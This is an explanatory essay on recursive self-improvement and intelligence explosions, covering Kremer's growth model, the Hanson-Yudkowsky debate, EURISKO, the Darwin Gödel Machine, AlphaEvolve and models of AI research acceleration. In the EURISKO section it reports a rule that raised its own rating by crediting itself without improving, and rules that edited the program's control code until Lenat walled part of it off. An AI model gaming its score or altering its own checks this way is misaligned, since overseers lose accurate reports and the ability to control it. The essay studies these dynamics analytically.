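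Population and technology might still have risen together for some other reason, so Kremer looked for places that had lost contact with one another. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. Larger regions had more people and so, in his model, more inventors. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, had died out. The chance of getting this order at random is 1 in 120.

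Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also matches the order of the regions better than their actual population densities. It predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, while Kremer's source gives 0.36.

Ideas can get harder to find while growth speeds up, so Kremer's result is compatible with Bloom's. Kremer considers a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so the percentage gain shrinks as technology advances. The growth rate of population is then proportional to roughly P^(2/3) instead of P. The growth exponent falls from 2 to about 1.67, which is still well above 1, so growth still accelerates. This happens because inventions fed more people, and the extra people more than made up for the smaller gains.

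The loop ended because people became richer. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person rose. At low incomes, more money had meant that more children survived, but at higher incomes people chose to have fewer children. Better technology no longer led to proportionately more people, and population growth has slowed since the 1960s. In 1960, the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the earlier population trend and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion and grows by less than 1% a year.

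The acceleration stopped because one link in the loop weakened, though technology went on improving without it. None of the four ways of stopping describes this well, since food did not run out, the process did not destroy what it needed, and diminishing returns had not been enough to stop it. No technology in this case designed its successor alone, which shows that weak recursion can also produce faster-than-exponential growth.

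### Whether one team can pull ahead

Kremer's loop involved most of humanity. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asks whether a small group could run such a loop by itself and leave everyone else behind. He imagines a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret and uses each version to build the next, stopping only when its costs are so low that it could take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

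He grants that tools sometimes improve one another in short, strong cycles. But these cycles usually fade quickly, and he counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case he knows of is the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. Engelbart called this "augmenting human intellect", which he defined as increasing a person's ability to understand complex problems and solve them (quoted in Nielsen, 2015). In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, but he expected the method to achieve a lot.

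Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson says the tools don't seem to have made the team much more productive, even at improving the tools. He doubts that a few more key insights would have helped, because a good tool also needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

If he is right, UberTool's secrecy would deprive it of the small improvements that outsiders make, but it would lose its lead if it shared its tools. Computers did improve enormously, and Engelbart's ideas had a lasting influence, but thousands of companies shared the work and the benefits.

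One failed team is limited evidence, especially since it ran out of money. Still, a team whose tools made it several times as productive as its rivals would probably have found a way to pay for itself. Yudkowsky accepts that Engelbart failed and blames the weakness of the loop. The new tools helped the engineers a little, but not enough for them to build even more helpful ones. In his comparison with bonds, the interest was too low. UberTool would need a much higher return, as well as thousands of small improvements made without outside help. An AI company might try to get these from many copies of its own model, an option Engelbart did not have.

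### Brains that stay the same

Yudkowsky replies to all these examples that the brains of the people doing the inventing did not improve. Knowledge and tools accumulated and made further discoveries easier, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. In his view, the history of tools shows only how fast improvement happens when the brain, the most important part of the loop, stays the same.

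To illustrate the difference, Yudkowsky imagines that Intel's engineers are software running on the chips they design. Every doubling of chip speed makes them think twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment. Yudkowsky says the scenario isn't realistic, and that minds that were better as well as faster would be more interesting.

His calculation assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but in the chip industry doublings have become harder over time. The table shows how long ten doublings would take with and without the 14% increase in difficulty. In every case, the first doubling takes 18 months and the number of researchers stays constant.

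| Effect of faster chips on research | Doublings equally hard | Each doubling 14% harder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 years | 29.6 years |
| Slight, as Yudkowsky guessed for Intel | 14.4 years | 28.2 years |
| Half of the work speeds up with the chips | 9.0 years | 16.5 years |
| All of the work speeds up with the chips | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |

Harder ideas nearly double the total time in the top row but add only six months in the bottom row. Diminishing returns as strong as those Bloom and his colleagues found would therefore greatly slow a fixed number of human researchers, but would hardly slow researchers who got faster with every new chip. A temporary stall would also matter less. If chips stopped improving until researchers had done another ten years of thinking, researchers running 64 times as fast would finish it in under two months.

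The third row is less favourable to Yudkowsky. Half of the work still runs at human speed, so if the doublings are equally hard, none can take less than nine months, and growth soon becomes nearly exponential. Speeding up half of the work saves only half as much time as speeding up all of it would.

Tim Tyler, a commenter who had argued that chip design was already recursive, replied that culture and machines make people more capable, so their effective intelligence has been improving all along. According to Kremer's evidence, growth accelerated for ten thousand years with much the same brains because the population increased, so an unchanged brain is not enough to explain why a loop stays slow. This does not help sceptics, though, because it suggests that a process could also accelerate by producing more researchers of fixed ability.

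Hanson called Yudkowsky's model extremely stark and complained that it leaves out the usual parts of even the simplest models of economic growth. In the model, for example, the engineers' robots and instruments speed up along with their thinking. A modern chip spends roughly three months in the factory, and faster thinking alone wouldn't shorten that. If no doubling could take less than three months, then with equally hard doublings, the ten in the bottom row would take about 4.4 years instead of 3. From the fourth doubling on, growth would be exponential, with one doubling every three months.

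## Programs that rewrite themselves

Some programs, unlike an optimising compiler, search for ways to improve themselves, and companies have begun using a few of them to speed up AI training. These programs are the most direct trials of recursive self-improvement so far. In each one, only some parts could change, and the parts that stayed fixed explain much of how far it improved.

### Three levels of self-change

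Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels. At the lowest level, a program rewrites its code without getting better at anything, like a computer virus that changes its appearance to avoid detection. The middle level is ordinary self-improvement, as in a genetic algorithm, with gains that shrink as the easy improvements run out. At the top level, recursive self-improvement, a program replaces its own algorithm several times and gets better at doing so. In theory, he adds, its improvements would grow larger as it went on. This makes his definition stricter than the one given at the start, which allows for diminishing returns. In 2015, he knew of no working program at the top level.

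He also describes two ways a program could find improvements. It could search every program up to some length for one it can prove is better, which would take far too long. Or it could work like an engineer and test its replacements.

### EURISKO

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to the code for concepts it already had. It used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose what to try next. AM reached new areas of mathematics where it needed new heuristics, but it couldn't write them.

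Lenat's next program, described in *EURISKO* (1983), could change its own rules because it stored them in the same form as the concepts they worked on. For example, one rule was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to another rule by changing an "and" in that rule's conditions to an "or". The new version looked relevant much more often but wasn't actually relevant any more often, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules against making such changes again. Two of these, one in altered form, became permanent.

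EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game where each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Its fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Many of its ideas exploited loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so that the 100 left after the first hit could still run the ship.

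EURISKO spent about 1,300 hours of computing on the game. Lenat checked the results every 12 hours or so, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%.

EURISKO's rules also guided mutations in a simulation of evolving animals. The animals hardly improved under random mutation, but they improved quickly when the rules changed related traits together, such as thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat. This supports the view that planning can avoid some of the waste in natural selection.

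Improving the rules themselves was harder. In mathematics, EURISKO produced 11 useful new rules in 500 hours of running, but no powerful ones specific to the field. Lenat had also let EURISKO edit the code that controlled its own activity, and these edits always caused bugs. One rule earned nearly the highest possible rating by listing itself as one of the discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Since the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, Lenat had to add a small part that they couldn't change.

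Progress was slow partly because rules took so much effort to test. Lenat noted that testing a rule took about ten times as much effort as testing a concept, because it could mean creating and testing a dozen concepts first. Each round of improving the rules therefore took much longer than a round of using them.

The other reason was that random changes to code usually break it. AM had largely avoided this problem because its programming language, Lisp, is so close to mathematics that altered code often still defined a sensible concept. For EURISKO, Lenat had to invent a notation in which altered rules would usually make sense, and he entered 146 concepts by hand for the war game alone. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, agrees that a discovery program needs a notation closely tied to meaning. He adds that AM had seemed likely to lead to automated super-mathematicians, but none had appeared.

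EURISKO depended on Lenat for its notation and for much of the judgment about which rules were good. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible version until powerful agents based on large language models arrived.

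Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement for proof, arguing that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. Their system, the DGM, improves a coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
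2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The DGM tests the new agent on 10 programming problems. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents get another 140.
4. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The agents could change their own tools and working methods, but the language model, the tests, the archive and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed.

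The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. The first agent solved 20% of the problems it attempted. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50%. It could edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and it could make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The run took about two weeks, with two cycles running at once, so each cycle took about eight hours. The researchers also report significant language model costs.

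Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the DGM in which the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off. This suggests that the DGM's later gains depended on its agents getting better at making changes, which is what makes the self-improvement recursive.

They also put newer or different language models into the first agent and the best one. The table shows the share of SWE-bench problems each combination solved.

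| Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

With the first agent, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one, but with the best agent it scored 9.5 percentage points higher. Better code around a model can therefore increase the benefit of upgrading the model. But the DGM could not produce the newer model itself, and the researchers say the underlying model's abilities limit the whole system. They don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

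The test also limits what the experiment could show. A score of 20% can double only twice before it nears the maximum of 100%, so even a runaway process would appear to level off.

SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now rates it that way. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

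These flaws make the absolute scores unreliable, but they matter less for the comparison between the first agent and the best one, because both used the same model and were tested on the same problems. The main danger is that the DGM selected agents that happened to suit quirks of the tests. That can't explain all of the gain, because the agent it developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on a separate benchmark, Polyglot, where the first agent scored 14.2%.

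### What AlphaEvolve gave back to Google

The DGM never changed the language model it relied on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that helped train its own underlying models but didn't redesign them.

AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs that solve some problem. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the better ones, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best scores influence which programs the models receive next. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user usually supplies the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can therefore improve almost any program that a computer can score, but it doesn't choose its own goals or rewrite its own search method.

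AlphaEvolve found a way to make one of the core calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and it simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

Speeding up the calculation by 23% cut training time by only 1% because the calculation was a small part of training. A 23% speedup reduces the calculation's own running time by about 19%, so a 1% overall reduction implies that it took up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have cut training time by only about 5%.

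AlphaEvolve uses Gemini and makes Gemini cheaper to train, so the loop is real, but it is weak. If each round of searching would find a 1% saving anyway, and a 1% saving makes the next round 1% more productive, then the next round finds 1.01%. The first saving has added only 0.01 percentage points, so k for these knock-on gains is about 0.01. They add up to almost nothing, as with a microphone so far from its loudspeaker that the first echo is barely audible. The loop would sustain itself only if each 1% saving led to another 1% that nobody would have found otherwise.

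Even a k of 0.01 is probably too high. Training the same model in 1% less time doesn't make it any better at finding improvements, just as a compiler that runs faster still applies the same optimisations. Google could use the saved computing time for a slightly larger training run, but 1% more computing makes very little difference to a model's ability.

Gains from new searches can still add up without much feedback. If every round cut training time by another 1%, training time would halve after 69 rounds. If each round also ran faster in proportion, the 69 rounds would take about as long as 50 rounds at the original speed. But someone would have to keep finding targets where another 1% could be saved.

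The labour saving may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising this kind of calculation now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. But as Ord points out, a fast loop may cover only a small part of the work.

### Automated experiments on a small model

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which lets a coding agent run training experiments by itself. According to VentureBeat, the agent edits the training code for a small language model, usually trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text. The agent keeps the change if the result improves and undoes it otherwise. One overnight run completed 126 experiments and cut the prediction error by about 3%.

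In a two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes. Roughly 20 of them gave improvements that also worked on larger models. Together they cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours. adlrocha says in *Auto-research* that one of the changes fixed something the people who wrote the code had missed.

An 11% saving in two days is much larger than AlphaEvolve's 1%, and it seems fast by human standards. Training GPT-2 took 168 hours in 2019, and people had already made it about 83 times faster in seven years. At that average pace, another 11% would take about two months. However, much of the earlier progress came from newer chips. The first systematic search of any code also probably finds the easiest improvements, so the agent might not find another 11% in the next two days.

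The agent also wasn't improving itself. It ran on an advanced commercial model, while the model it improved was far too weak to do the research. For recursive self-improvement, a company would have to apply the discoveries to the models that power its research agents, and testing a change to those models takes much more computing.

METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, treats the results from AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as anecdotes (METR, 2026). It suggests comparing agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, because the record of past entries shows how fast people reduced the training time.

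### Editing the way changes are made

The DGM's agents could edit their own tools, but they looked for improvements by following a fixed procedure written by people. This worked because the task was coding, so an agent that got better at the task also got better at changing its own code, which would not happen if the task were writing poetry.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. Its system combines the code that performs a task and the code that proposes changes in one program, which can rewrite either part. The system developed ways to remember earlier attempts and track which changes had helped. It improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, two tasks on which the DGM did poorly unless people adapted it.

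They then tested the part that proposes changes on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and it remained effective. In a further test, nearly all the benefit came from this part rather than from the code that performed the earlier tasks. The system had improved its method of improving, which is a clear example of what Good called type II learning.

But on coding, the new system's gains were comparable to the DGM's. Making the procedure editable let the process work on more kinds of task, but didn't clearly make it faster. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't yet show self-accelerating improvement.

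*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other systems. Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while working on a problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates agents by how well their descendants perform, so it can favour an agent that scores badly now but leads to better ones later, which natural selection can't do.

### Which theoretical limits matter in practice

Yampolskiy collects more than a dozen possible obstacles to recursive self-improvement, many from the theory of computation. Several apply mainly to programs that require proof. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being intelligent. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so a program can't fully verify the reasoning of a successor that uses the same system. These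 results are a serious problem for a Gödel machine, but the DGM avoids them by relying on test results instead of proofs, although test results can be wrong.

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposes a different limit, on how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself. He measures the information in a program by the length of the shortest description that produces it. If a program rewrites itself without outside input, the first version and n fully determine the nth version. Writing n takes about log₂ n bits, so after a million rewrites the program has gained at most about 20 bits of information.

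The proof is sound, but this kind of information is a poor measure of ability. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and became better than any human player. Its learning algorithm and the rules of Go fit into a short program. That program, the random numbers it used and the length of training determine the finished player, so by Mahoney's measure AlphaGo Zero gained almost no information from its training.

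*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reaches a similar result for the DGM. If the language model and other outside resources stay fixed, editing the agent can't add to the problems it could solve in principle, because the original could simulate every later version. Yampolskiy sketches an argument that a program able to produce a more intelligent successor must already be as capable as that successor. Neither argument accounts for running time, so a program that needs a thousand years to solve a problem counts as being as capable as one that needs a day, though only the faster one is useful.

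Yampolskiy also cites the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Real programming problems are a tiny, unusual subset of these, and language models have learned a lot about them from human code. Physical limits on computing are firm, but Yampolskiy accepts that they are far away.

His less mathematical obstacles, such as the build-up of errors, are more relevant to the programs that people have built. If a fault doesn't affect the test score, later versions inherit it and may add others, until the program fails or misjudges its successors. The DGM discards agents that can no longer edit code, and its archive lets it return to an earlier version, but neither measure detects a fault that the tests miss.

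Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an improvement. A change may make a program better at chess but worse at poker, and Yampolskiy notes that nobody knows how to test for intelligence far above the human level. EURISKO's self-crediting rule showed that a program can raise its score without improving. AlphaEvolve works well for finding faster ways to do calculations because a computer can check the answers and time each method. But to find out whether a new training method produces a model that does better research, a company may have to train the model, have it do research for months and ask people to judge the results.

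## The software loop on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose AI systems take over all the work of improving AI, and nobody adds another chip. In this software loop, the systems can still look for better algorithms, training methods and data. The closest earlier comparison is a fire in a sealed room, with chips in place of air, but chips keep working for years instead of being used up, and better software gets more out of each one. Progress could therefore speed up for a while. It could also slow down from the start because improvements get harder to find.

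In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine this case. They suppose that AI can do everything a remote researcher at a leading AI company can do.

The number of automated researchers could be very large from the first day. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as a human expert needs no more computing power than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that such an AI might need thousands of seconds to do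 what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

Eth and Davidson guess that the extra labour would cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two months. Later doublings would be quicker or slower depending on the strength of the feedback.

### The research equation

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

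dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage gain from the same effort, and if β is 0, that gain stays the same.

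With a fixed number of human researchers, L is constant and the growth exponent p is 1 − β. Growth is then slower than exponential whenever improvements get harder to find.

If AI does the research, L depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = CA

where C is the amount of computing available to run them. Putting this into the research equation gives

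dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since C is fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Replacing people with AI adds λ to the exponent. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. A larger stock of chips would make every stage faster but would not change p.

In this calculation, progress means running more copies of a researcher whose ability never changes. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it therefore describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He considers it a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more than adding copies.

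It also assumes that people no longer contribute to the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when some research tasks can still be done only by people. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour per chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks left to people. Running more copies of an AI can't complete tasks that it lacks the ability to do. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even unlimited AI labour would make research only ten times as fast.

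### When progress fizzles and when it accelerates

Eth and Davidson combine λ and β into one number, r, which equals λ/β. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles. An r above 1 means the same as λ being greater than β. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, which is a different number.)

In one illustration, an AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of copies only doubles.

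Now suppose the work grows by half with each doubling, from two papers to three and then four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. Improvements are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If nothing else changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) would take at different values of r. The first doubling takes one month in every row, and λ is 1.

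| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings | Last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 85 years | 43 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.5 years | 15 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 6 months | 11 days |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 3 months | 1 day |

A fizzle can still be fast at first. With r at 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems today, counting gains from more and better chips as well as from software. But these gains would come when AI could already do all of its own research.

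### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on the research group Epoch AI, whose central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

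These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson raise them to allow for improvements made after a model's main training and for new abilities, each of which might double r. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they then reduce to about 0.5 to 2 because all the data come from years when researchers' computing power was growing. As the table shows, a thousandfold improvement would take 85 years if r is 0.5 and three months if r is 2. The adjustments are mostly judgement, and they are large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

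Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a later estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%.

Chan and colleagues use newer figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1. Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Eth and Davidson co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work.

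A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because the work of researchers working at the same time overlaps. The estimate may be high because Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting authors on published papers. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years instead of 17 months.

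Chan and colleagues discuss several other reasons for doubt. The estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently the chips can run one. Also, some past improvements worked only because computing power was growing. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves greatly on older designs in large training runs but only modestly in small ones. On a fixed stock of chips, researchers would find fewer improvements of that kind, so r would be lower. But a few brilliant researchers may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones can't, in which case counting copies understates the benefit of more capable AI.

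### Whether more researchers need more chips

AI researchers run on chips, and they also need chips for experiments, such as training a model with a new method to see whether it improves. If every good idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of computing, for example by planning carefully so that fewer experiments are needed. If σ is below 1, it can't, and at σ = 0 extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

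Suppose labour and computing start equally important, and labour then increases a hundredfold while computing stays fixed. With σ at 2, the research effort rises about 30-fold. With σ at 0.5, it rises by only 98%, and no amount of labour can more than double it. Once research effort stops growing, p falls from 1 + λ − β back to 1 − β, as if a fixed group of people were doing the work. The loop could then accelerate only if improvements got easier to find.

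Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years, so if companies can easily replace labour with computing, they should have shifted their spending towards computing.

The answer depends on how Whitfill and Wu count experiments. They estimate σ at 2.58, which would allow an explosion, when they count the total computing used for research. The estimate falls to −0.10 when they count how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the margin of error includes zero, so this suggests that extra labour is almost useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because computing became cheaper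 relative to pay, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive.

Neither result is strong evidence, because the data consist of 27 yearly observations with many gaps. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, and they applied its ratio of one part research to three parts training to every company in every year. Their data therefore show no change in the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the −0.10 figure in particular could be badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which reports that most research and development computing goes to internal research and producing data rather than final training runs.

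Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, remove bugs before starting and stop a run as soon as the result was clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools around an existing model, need little computing.

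The argument that efficiency gains allow more experiments works only if small experiments are informative. On a fixed stock of chips, a company would probably use those gains to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. A full-scale experiment would still take as large a share of the chips as before. Whitfill and Wu note that efficiency gains therefore don't increase the number of full-scale experiments.

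AI researchers could get more out of a fixed stock of chips by learning more from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand of them in place of one large one. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But a fixed ability to extrapolate gives only a one-time gain. To escape the limit set by the chips, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments. No one has shown that this is possible, and a small test can easily miss an idea that works only at large scale, as the transformer largely did.

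*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five inputs that could hold the loop back: human labour, data, and computing for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. With no new chips, the three uses of computing compete for the same ones, since a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

### Scarce training data

Models need data as well as computing power. Much of their progress so far has come from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues say that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of improvement. Companies increasingly use synthetic data, which models generate. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from the attempts that succeed.

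AI research is only partly like this. A computer can measure whether a change makes training faster, but Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that the work involves many skills people learn only through experience. These include judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge clusters of computers. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed imagines trying to record such knowledge by having every employee of the chip maker TSMC wear a camera and explain their work aloud. He thinks collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would fail, and such delays could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

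Companies already face a version of this problem. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for training AI models. To build one that teaches models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. He warns that if you try to speed up too much, "you'll just produce slop".

Davidson replies that people need far less data than today's AI does. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more. A better learning algorithm is therefore possible, and an AI that found one could apply it to many fields without starting again in each. Davidson also expects companies to pay whatever is needed to get past shortages, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

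The example of the teenager shows that more efficient learning is possible, but not how long it would take to discover. It also leaves out what the teenager already knows about objects, distances and other people after 16 or more years in the physical world. Some data don't exist yet, such as the results of a biology experiment that takes six months. Such data arrive at a limited rate, however efficiently a model learns from them.

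### Why fixed-length cycles never reach infinity

When p is above 1, the growth equation reaches infinity in finite time. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove this for any process that improves at least that fast. They add that physical limits, such as a data centre's power supply and how fast it can move data, can rule it out.

Ord raises a more basic problem. The equation assumes that each tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but a real loop proceeds in steps. Training a leading model takes about three months, and the model can't help design its successor until that training is finished.

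Suppose each cycle adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. After successive cycles, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each cycle takes three months, A reaches that last value after 15 months. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², with time measured in cycles, A would reach infinity after three months. With fixed-length cycles, A stays finite however steeply the gains rise, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

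Infinity is possible again if the cycles get shorter. Ord proves that a loop made of separate steps reaches it in a finite time if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many parts.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

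Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If successive cycles take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so the loop never reaches infinity, however large the gain from each cycle. If cycle n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is about 100 years, and gains of only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough to reach infinity by then.

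Solomonoff's thought experiment meets both conditions, since each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. The AI researcher Hans Moravec later showed that speed need not double with each generation. Making the nth generation of computers n² times as fast as the first is enough, but n times as fast is too slow.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. In Solomonoff's example, growth would become exponential once the cycles reached their minimum length, as it did for the simulated chip engineers who had to wait three months for the factory.

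The minimum time an improvement takes differs between parts of the loop. Changing the tools around a model can take seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and developing the next generation of chip-making machines takes decades. Ord expects the fastest parts to run out of improvements soon if the slower parts stay the same.

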